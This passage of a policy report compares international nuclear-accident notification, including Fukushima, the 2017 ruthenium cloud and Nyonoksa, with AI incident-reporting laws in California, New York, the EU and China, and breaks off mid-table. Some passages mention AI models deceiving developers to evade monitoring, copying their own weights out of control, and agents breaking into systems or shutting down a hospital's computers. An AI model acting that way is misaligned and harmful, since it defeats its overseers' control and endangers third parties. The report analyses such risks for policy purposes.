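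An affected state could claim that a government had broken its duty to notify. It would first have to negotiate, and could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if the dispute remained unsettled after a year. States can opt out of both arbitration and the court when they join the convention. The radioactive iodine that threatened Polish children in 1986 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a ruling would come too late to protect anyone from it.

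The IAEA cannot declare an international nuclear emergency. Its Director General can issue a statement or call a meeting, but no formal finding triggers recommendations to all states as a WHO declaration does. Even a level 7 rating comes from the state that had the accident and has no legal effect on other states.

These gaps matter less than they would in health, because a large release is hard to hide. Neighbours can measure radioactivity in the air within minutes, as Forsmark did by accident, whereas a hospital abroad may not recognise a new virus for weeks. But a measurement shows only what has already arrived, not how much is still to come, and a government cannot evacuate a town in time if its first warning is the arrival of the radioactive cloud.

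If a government does not report a nuclear accident, WHO could still act under the health rules, which also cover radioactive releases. It could take up press reports of the accident and follow its usual steps, from asking the government for verification to declaring an emergency. The rules also require WHO to inform the IAEA immediately when a state's notification concerns the IAEA's field. However, WHO would depend heavily on the IAEA's experts, and it has never declared an emergency over radiation.

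## What happens when a nuclear release goes unreported or is reported late?

Governments seem to have rarely, if ever, reported an accident under the Convention's mandatory duty to notify. The IAEA does not appear to publish a count. The IAEA (2011) reported to its governing board that Japan had supplied information on the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant under Article 3, which covers accidents that a state may report but does not have to. Few other accidents since 1986 can have required notification if Japan did not have to report the worst one since Chernobyl.

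The IAEA gave no reason for the choice of article. The Convention covers releases that may cross a border as well as those that do, and on the first day nobody knew where the wind would take this one. That weakens the argument Japan could have made, that the release did not threaten other countries because the wind carried most of it over the Pacific. The choice of article matters legally because the Convention's list of technical details applies only to accidents that a state must report. In practice, Japan sent the IAEA more than 950 messages in under three months.

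The number of formal notifications also understates how often governments exchange warnings, because the IAEA runs the same emergency arrangements whether or not a state invokes a treaty. Japan did not invoke the companion treaty on assistance either, but it asked the IAEA for radiation experts on 15 March 2011, and the first team arrived within days.

### Fukushima: a government that reported, but slowly

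The earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March, and the tsunami cut off most of the plant's power about an hour later. The IAEA kept a log of what followed.

| Time on 11 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:42 | The IAEA's own earthquake specialists alert its emergency centre |
| 07:21 | The IAEA makes first contact with Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 08:30 | The IAEA publishes its first press statement |
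| 08:45 | Japan's first formal message arrives and mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 09:45 | Japan's second message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 20:02 | The IAEA sends governments its first full status report |

The IAEA therefore contacted Japan first, and it was preparing for a release from Fukushima Daiichi six minutes before Japan mentioned that plant in a formal message. It could do this because instruments all over the world detected the earthquake. If the accident had begun with a broken valve, the IAEA would have had to wait for Japan to report it.

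News of the explosions also took time to reach governments. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the building around reactor 1 at 06:36 UTC on 12 March. The IAEA informed its contact points about three hours later, after Japanese television had shown it. When there was an explosion at reactor 3 two days later, the IAEA confirmed it within 45 minutes.

Japan rated the accident at level 4 on the international event scale on 12 March, then raised the rating to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the maximum, on 12 April. By then most of the radioactive material had been in the environment for weeks. Other governments acted before Japan raised its rating. France's nuclear regulator publicly rated the accident at level 6 on 15 March. The next day the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone.

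The IAEA issued a press statement within three hours of the March 2011 earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, but its daily briefings for governments and the media began only on 14 March and mostly relayed what Japan had confirmed. Critics asked why the agency, with its staff of nuclear experts, was not giving its own assessment. Director General Yukiya Amano replied that the IAEA was not a nuclear safety watchdog and that its emergency arrangements dated from the 1980s.

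The IAEA promised to pass on "authenticated and verified" information, but under its definitions neither term means that the information is true. Authentication means confirming that a message comes from an official contact point, and verification means confirming that the message is clear, consistent and understood. Amano flew to Tokyo on 17 March to press for faster and fuller information, and the IAEA stationed liaison officers there to improve communication with the regulator.

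The action plan that member states approved that September widened the IAEA's role in an emergency by requiring it to analyse the available information and predict how the situation might develop. The agency could now state its own view of an accident, but the plan did not require governments to supply more data. The new role was most likely to help when a government was willing to share information but overwhelmed, as Japan's was.

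### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 3 October 2017, authorities in Austria and Norway reported traces of ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel and loses half its radioactivity in about a year. Other countries soon found it too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a later study drew on 176 measuring stations in 29 countries. The stations found almost no other radioactive substances. This ruled out a reactor accident, which would have released many at once.

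A cloud of ruthenium seems to have entered Romania from the east and moved across the country, though some commentators suspected a Romanian source because the highest reading came from Bucharest. The IAEA's *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017) shows that readings at all eight Romanian stations were below the detection limit on 28 September. The next day, five stations in the south and east of the country detected ruthenium. By 1 October the two stations nearest the Black Sea no longer detected it, while Arad, near the Hungarian border, had its first reading.

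Scientists used the same reasoning on a larger scale to trace the cloud to its source. Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, combined air measurements with a computer model of how the weather carries particles over long distances. They worked backwards from the readings by a variational method, which in its usual form looks for the release *x* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

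*J*(*x*) = Σ (*yᵢ* − *Hᵢx*)² / *rᵢ*² + penalty

Here *yᵢ* is the reading at station *i*, and *x* lists how much material escaped from a candidate site in each period. *Hᵢx* is the reading the weather model predicts for that release, and *rᵢ* is the expected error. The penalty discourages implausible releases. Researchers can repeat the calculation for many points on a map and compare how well each explains the readings. A site fits badly if the wind would have taken its cloud to Spain, where stations found nothing, or to Romania on the wrong day.

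The southern Urals were the best fit for the source of the release. The French radiation institute, IRSN (2018), concluded that the release occurred between the Volga and the Urals in late September. It had earlier estimated the amount at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). The levels in western Europe were harmless, but IRSN thought a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site.

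Some sensitive stations also found ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days, so scientists can use it to estimate when the fuel left the reactor. The ratio suggested that this had happened only one and a half to two years earlier, whereas fuel normally cools for about three years before reprocessing.

That left open whether the fuel came from a power station or a weapons programme. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared four air filters from before and after the release with one that was running in Vienna as the cloud passed. The stable ruthenium isotopes on the contaminated filter matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. The study had only one contaminated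 filter, but its difference from the other four was far too large to be natural.

Hopp and colleagues considered the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals the most likely origin of the release. Mayak routinely handles this type of fuel. It also had a contract to make a compact, unusually radioactive cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, and making it required fresher fuel than usual. Mayak cancelled the contract in December 2017 because it could not produce the source.

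### Russia's denial

Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns Mayak, said there had been no incident at any of its sites. Russian commentators suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA publicly rejected that idea.

In November, Russia's weather service complicated the denial by confirming that concentrations had been "extremely high" in several parts of the country in late September, according to NucNet, including in Argayash, a settlement near Mayak. The environment ministry called its own weather service's assessment "incompetent", as The Moscow Times (2017) reported, and said the levels were well below the permitted limit. Both statements could be true, since a concentration can be hundreds of times higher than usual and still be safe to breathe.

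Russian officials also made technical arguments. A deputy director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' nuclear safety institute said that a release at Mayak would have raised contamination around the plant to hundreds of thousands of times normal levels. In a rebuttal carried by World Nuclear News, the Russian side argued that the plant's automatic monitors would have recorded a leak of 250 terabecquerels. A Russian inspector who visited Mayak in November 2017 said he had found nothing unusual.

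These arguments would be strong if outsiders could check them. The safety institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018 and agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had escaped, but did not agree on the source. According to *2017*, a statement by ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, the group asked Russia about taking measurements on site and received no positive answer. Measurements of the soil around Mayak could have done much to settle the dispute.

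### What the IAEA kept to its members

The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region whether they had measured ruthenium and whether anything on their territory could explain it. None reported an event that could have been the cause. On 13 October the IAEA sent member states a two-part report through its restricted website, with readings from 36 countries, a map and an assessment of the health risk, which was negligible.

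The IAEA sent out its report on the ruthenium-106 plume but did not publish it. A Russian energy blog leaked the report six days later and claimed that it cleared Russia. The blog was wrong, according to *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017) by Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group. The IAEA had written that it could not identify a location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". German and French institutes had pointed to the southern Urals several days before the IAEA sent its report.

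The secrecy also made the leaked report hard to use. Haverkamp, who works for anti-nuclear campaign groups, writes in *Clarity, secrecy and fake news around ruthenium-106 measurements* that the IAEA would neither confirm nor deny that the report was genuine, because the original was confidential. He adds that the Dutch regulator refused to release a copy in case it caused international tensions. The IAEA marked its updated table of 24 November "free for public use", but ENSREG noted that only registered users of the restricted website could open it. National regulators eventually posted the table themselves. *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2020), on the website of the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, is dated more than two years after the ruthenium release.

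Even the updated table omitted the most important Russian data, the high readings near Mayak, which the weather service had by then disclosed. It listed seven Russian stations, of which only St Petersburg had detected ruthenium. The IAEA was compiling what governments chose to submit, so anyone relying on the table alone would have seen hardly any sign of a Russian source.

Russia may not have broken the Convention even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, because the IAEA considered the levels in Europe too low to matter for safety. An official at the plant could not have been sure on the first day that the levels would be that low, which is an argument for reporting. But nobody outside Russia knows what its officials knew at the time.

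The IAEA handled a smaller unexplained detection more openly in June 2020. A Swedish station in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network detected traces of caesium and ruthenium. The test-ban organisation mentioned them on Twitter, and the IAEA learned of the tweet when journalists asked about it. The next day the IAEA asked 44 European states for data and for permission to publish their answers. Its report, *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), was public within a week of the first question.

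The IAEA also used its wider role to assess the evidence. It concluded from the mixture of substances that the likely source was a reactor in operation or under maintenance, and that a reprocessing plant or spent fuel pool was unlikely. But every state that replied said it knew of no event on its territory that could have caused the release. The IAEA said, in almost the same words as in 2017, that it could not identify the location unless the responsible state reported it.

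### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom specialists. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuel rocket engine had exploded and that radiation levels were normal. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the statement from their website. Two days after the explosion Rosatom acknowledged that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for the engine.

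Russia's weather service later reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had risen to between 4 and 16 times the normal level. It also identified short-lived radioactive substances that form when atoms split, which suggested a working reactor rather than a radioactive battery. In October an American official told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia has not confirmed this.

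Four stations in the test-ban network recorded the event, three that measure ground vibrations and one that measures very low-frequency sound. These instruments can show that something exploded, and roughly when and where, but only the network's air samplers can show whether it was nuclear. Within days, two samplers in Russia stopped sending data, followed by two more. Russian officials told the test-ban organisation that there were communication problems, but also pointed out that sending the data was voluntary because the treaty is not in force. Some of the stations later resumed and began to send the missing data. The interruption showed that a state can switch off monitoring equipment on its own territory when other countries most want the readings.

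Russia could argue that it did not have to notify anyone. The Convention covers radioactive power sources only in spacecraft, so an "isotope power source" for a missile falls outside it. A reactor inside a missile is arguably covered, but only if the release mattered for another country's safety. A Norwegian station near the border found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine in the days after the explosion, but Norway's radiation authority could not tell whether the explosion was the source. The Soviet Union's 1986 promise to report military accidents voluntarily did not oblige Russia to report this one.

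### Why detection does not force an explanation

A government whose reactor has caught fire gains little by saying nothing, because neighbours' instruments would soon reveal a large release, as those at Forsmark did in 1986. The government might delay the news by a day or two, but it would then face questions about the delay as well as the accident.

A government may have more reason to deny a smaller release. Other countries may find out that something happened and roughly where, but they need evidence from the site to establish who was at fault. Admitting the release could lead to demands for compensation, lost contracts or questions about a secret weapon. A denial damages the country's credibility somewhat but may have few other consequences, particularly if the radiation abroad is harmless and other governments have more pressing disputes with the country.

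International pressure is also weaker than in health. In 2019 WHO published a list of what Tanzania had not told it about a suspected Ebola case. The Convention would not have prevented the IAEA from saying publicly in 2017 that Russia had not supplied the readings from around Mayak. But the IAEA had no formal procedure for doing so, and it needs Russia's cooperation in much of its other work.

Detection can also come too late to protect people. Many stations collect particles on a filter for a week before a laboratory examines them. The ruthenium escaped in late September, the first public reports came on 3 October, and Germany's radiation authority named the southern Urals on 8 October. This would have been far too late for anyone near the source who needed to stay indoors. Stations that measure continuously can raise an alarm much sooner but are less sensitive to small amounts.

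### Inspectors on site at Zaporizhzhia

In Ukraine, the IAEA can report on conditions inside a plant before any radioactive material escapes. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and IAEA experts have been stationed there since September of that year. They can hear shelling, inspect damage and check whether the cooling systems have electricity, so the public does not have to rely only on Russia's and Ukraine's conflicting accounts.

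Their reports have been especially useful on the plant's power supply. Its reactors are shut down, but cooling their fuel still requires electricity. By late 2025 the plant had lost all outside power at least ten times, and in September and October of that year it ran on diesel generators for a month. Radiation monitors abroad could not have detected this danger, because no radioactive material had escaped.

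The experts can also check rumours. In July 2023 Ukraine's president warned that Russian troops had placed objects resembling explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings. The IAEA asked for access, but its experts could not check this urgent claim for about a month. When they reached the roofs of units 3 and 4, they saw no explosives, and their findings helped to calm fears of an imminent attack on the plant. The IAEA is also cautious about assigning blame. After drones hit the site in April 2024, it described the damage but did not say who had launched them.

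The Convention does not require these reports, since the plant has had no release that would trigger the duty to notify. If there were one, it might be unclear who should report it, because the Convention applies to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", and Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the plant while Russia controls it. The Convention's communication channels have still been useful. In a June 2022 IAEA statement that FluTrackers (2022) reposted, Director General Rafael Grossi credited the existing emergency framework with helping the agency inform the world about Ukraine.

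The experts need a safe route across the front line as well as both governments' consent. In February 2025 fighting prevented a replacement team from reaching the plant, and the experts already there had to stay weeks longer than planned. The next team travelled through Russian-held territory, over Ukraine's objections.

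## Who receives confidential AI incident reports, and whom may they tell?

Depending on where it does business, an AI company that loses control of a system may have to report to an emergency-management office in California, a financial regulator in New York, the European Commission or an internet regulator in China. Most of the rules on sharing these reports cover what the recipients may tell other parts of their own government. They do little for a foreign country where the system caused harm.

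### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. An expert group he had commissioned recommended collecting reports of harm from AI systems already in use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfect safety policies could not prevent every bad outcome, and that existing regulators could act on some reports of harm without new powers over AI.

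The law covers companies that train "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
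- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
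- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can qualify without causing any harm. A company does not have to report the theft of its model weights if nobody has been hurt. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and cost it a few million dollars, the incident would probably not qualify either, unless the agent also deceived its developer. These narrow triggers miss many incidents that other companies could learn from.

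The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force, so Cal OES may not be the first to know. The report to Cal OES must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but does not have to list the countries affected.

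Cal OES takes these reports through a confidential online portal that is also open to the public, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An engineer or a customer can use it to report an incident that a company has kept quiet. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, whereas WHO must assess reports from unofficial sources.

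The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither has to. Before sending them, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

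This list of recipients does not include foreign governments, other American states or other AI companies. SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES to contact them, but an official who wanted to warn Canada about an incident would have no clear authority to do so. The safer course would be to send the report to the federal government, which might not pass it on. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the health rules' conditions for sharing a confidential report.

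From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since only a handful of companies train models of this size, Cal OES may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep those companies anonymous.

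A company with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. Cal OES may let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is about as strict or stricter. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving some of the reports its law was meant to produce.

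### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text borrows key definitions from California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days.

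New York's reporting period can also start earlier than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York requires a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred. A company that finds suspicious entries in its logs might have to report to New York within three days of finding them, but could investigate for weeks before California's 15 days begin.

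In New York, the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, the public can also submit reports, and a report must contain the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The original bill had the Attorney General oversee companies' safety plans, but the final version gives this role to the new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Attorney General can still sue companies that fail to report.

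PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, an unsigned summary of the final bill, describes the reports as confidential. It lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office must send state leaders an anonymised report every year from 2028, leaving out sensitive information. The office can also make its own rules, for example to require follow-up reports after an incident. This gives New York more room than California to fix a weak reporting form without new legislation.

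Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure on frontier AI. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, Illinois lawmakers were considering a bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans and undergo annual outside audits.

A federal law could override all these state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Government Technology reported in December 2025 that a new presidential order sought to limit states' authority over AI and put some of their broadband funding at risk.

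### The federal government

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin's autumn 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, names two bills that have stalled in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act. Companies may still choose to tell federal officials about an incident, and California may forward a report.

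Leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, promising to identify and fix safety problems. The accord does not require them to report to a regulator and sets no deadlines.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. But it is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin point out that its recommendations would need enforceable measures behind them. They consider this a problem for the planned US–China channel for incident reports, because neither government now receives the information it would have to send.

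Some industries have federal reporting duties. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the road safety regulator, which publishes data from the reports. Makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and many of those reports appear in a public database. Carmakers and device makers have worked under these rules for years, which weakens the claim that companies will report only if everything stays secret. But a crash report reveals much less about how to build or misuse the technology than a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls.

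### The European Union's reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, which do sensitive work in areas such as hiring, policing and medicine.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

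A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European definition is much broader than California's. An AI system that illegally rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity could cause a serious incident in Europe, even if nobody is physically hurt. But a near miss does not meet the definition, because the harm must have already happened.

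"Without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta refused to sign. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

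For high-risk systems, the Act itself sets similar deadlines of two, ten and 15 days. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the body that checks products on sale) in the member state where the incident happened. A hospital or employer that uses the system and discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then that authority.

These high-risk duties were meant to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the rules they depend on. Those rules will cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, the incident duty applies to few systems, although older rules on medical devices and other products still require reports.

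### Where a European report can go

A national authority that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk system must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. It has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, for example an equality commission.

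The notification to the Commission follows the EU's general rules on unsafe products. Under those rules, authorities send alerts through a system called Safety Gate, and the Commission forwards them to the other member states. A German authority that finds a dangerous fault in an AI medical device can therefore warn the French authority without negotiating a special agreement. Safety Gate also connects Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU. This forwarding is the closest equivalent in any AI law to the IAEA's duty to pass on notifications.

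The path is less clear for general-purpose models, which probably carry a greater risk of a worldwide incident. The company reports directly to the AI Office, and the Act has no equivalent step-by-step procedure for the Office to send the report to all member states. The obvious place for the Office to raise an incident is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where every member state has a representative, and the Office can decide how much to tell them.

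Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and other confidential information. Under the same article, this protection must not affect their duties to exchange information and disseminate warnings, so an official cannot treat confidentiality as a complete bar to warning another member state. But unlike the health rules, the article does not list the circumstances that justify a warning, and a cautious official may wait for a superior to decide.

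Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. This is the clearest legal basis in these AI laws for giving a company's confidential report to a foreign government. However, the article does not require them to share anything, and it does not cover a country that has no such arrangement when an incident happens.

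The Act doesn't require anyone to publish a serious-incident report. Some information could still reach the public through Safety Gate, whose website lists dangerous products, mostly consumer goods. A faulty AI toy might appear there. If a chatbot's underlying model helped someone attack a power grid, the report would go instead to the AI Office, which has no duty to announce it.

### The scientific panel's alerts

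The AI Act has one warning procedure that does not begin with a company's report. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the criteria for the strictest rules. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

The Commission may then decide to investigate, after informing the Board. It can demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. If necessary, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

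Like WHO's power to act on unofficial sources, the panel is useful because a company cannot prevent an alert by staying silent. If outside researchers publish evidence that a model can evade its safeguards, the panel can alert the AI Office before anyone is harmed. But the alert goes only to the AI Office, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or warn governments outside the EU. The panel also has no automatic right to see the confidential incident reports, so it might have to issue an alert without the best evidence.

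### China and other countries

China's main incident deadlines come from cybersecurity law rather than a separate AI law. Under national rules in force since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Most companies have four hours to report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

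These rules would cover an AI agent that caused a large data leak or shut down an important service. They fit less well when a model deceives its developer inside a laboratory without breaching a network. China's 2023 rules on generative AI separately require providers that find illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This can produce many reports about forbidden speech that reveal little about loss of control.

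In China, provincial regulators quickly pass serious reports to the national regulator. But according to Lee and Hedlin, responsibility for AI is divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and others, and some agencies lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records.

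Sending information abroad is harder. A Chinese rule from 2021 gives makers of network products 48 hours to report a security flaw to the industry ministry. It also forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in widely used American AI software might therefore be able to warn its developer but not the US government.

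Vietnam has a broader duty to report AI incidents. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of a serious incident and deal with it, suspending or withdrawing the system if necessary. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is less strict. It requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to give the science ministry the results of their risk management, but it sets no deadline for reporting each incident.

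### How common are working arrangements?

Few countries have both a duty to report AI incidents and evidence that anyone uses it. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compared 24 countries for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Using public information up to 31 August 2026, they found "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses in only six.

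A country counted only if it had an official channel for AI incident reports, a legal duty to report and a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a particular incident. The comparison included local laws and applied EU law to France, Germany and Italy. Because the record had to be public, a country with a strict law could still fail if its authorities had published nothing about using it. This is a reasonable test of whether a system works, but it puts confidential systems at a disadvantage, because some governments may be handling incidents that outside researchers cannot find.

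Near misses counted for less than the indicator's name suggests. A country could get the second-highest grade, which was enough to count as stable, without covering near misses or having formal arrangements to pass on incident information. The six countries therefore may not all share such lessons with others.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also credit seven countries with stable arrangements for notifying others about risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. They looked for membership of networks of cyber-emergency teams, information-sharing agreements that cover AI, joint safety notices, and multinational exercises. These can all help a warning reach other countries, but none is a legal duty to tell another country about an incident. They also chose their sample partly for the availability of public information, so the share of countries with stable arrangements may well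 be lower elsewhere.

### Does anyone have to tell the country that was harmed?

None of the AI laws in the table requires a government to tell a foreign country that an AI incident has harmed its people or systems. The partial exception is the EU's system for high-risk products, through which the Commission forwards alerts to the other member states and three close neighbours.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient | Secrecy and public summary | Onward sharing |
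|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, mostly involving death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Exempt from records requests; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Optional, to state bodies and the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2028 | Annual report to state leaders |
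| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident involving a highly capable model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Confidential; no required summary | Warnings allowed; foreign regulators only under confidentiality arrangements |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Authority where the incident happened | Confidential; some product alerts are public | Commission must be told, and it forwards product alerts to member states |
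| US federal law | No general duty | None | None | Public data in some industries | None |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Serious network incident | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator, or the infrastructure's supervisor and police | No required summary | Up and across the Chinese government |
| Vietnam, AI law | Serious AI incident | Promptly | National authorities | No required summary | No duty to inform other countries |

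Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which shuts down the computers of a hospital in São Paulo, and two patients die. The company must tell Cal OES within 15 days, or another authority within 24 hours if more patients are in danger. Cal OES may forward the report to the federal government. If the company also sells the model in Europe, it may have to inform the AI Office, because the reporting duty for general-purpose models does not expressly exclude incidents outside Europe. Three public authorities could then know which model was responsible without any of them having to tell Brazil.

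Brazilian doctors would know that the computers had failed, but they might not know that an AI agent had caused the failure or that the agent was still running. SB 53 does not forbid the company to discuss its own incident, so it could tell them, though its lawyers might advise against it.

Brazil could require companies that sell AI systems there to report incidents to its own regulator, as the EU does. It would then have a right to the information without depending on California or Washington. A large market can probably enforce such a rule, but a small country has less leverage, particularly if the company has no office or customers there and its AI agent reached the country over the internet.

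## Which channels between governments could carry an AI incident report?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It seems to be the only arrangement between governments specifically for this purpose. Several international bodies work on AI risks, but they compare test methods, collect press articles, publish companies' answers to questionnaires or summarise research. None has a procedure for taking a confidential report from one government and passing it to others.

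### How the US–China channel came about

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments then held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should start an AI dialogue.

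On 20 September, after meeting China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The idea seemed more urgent because, that summer, AI agents had broken into the systems of organisations unconnected to their developers.

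Trump and Xi approved the channel during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. The White House announced it on 25 September and China's State Council on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
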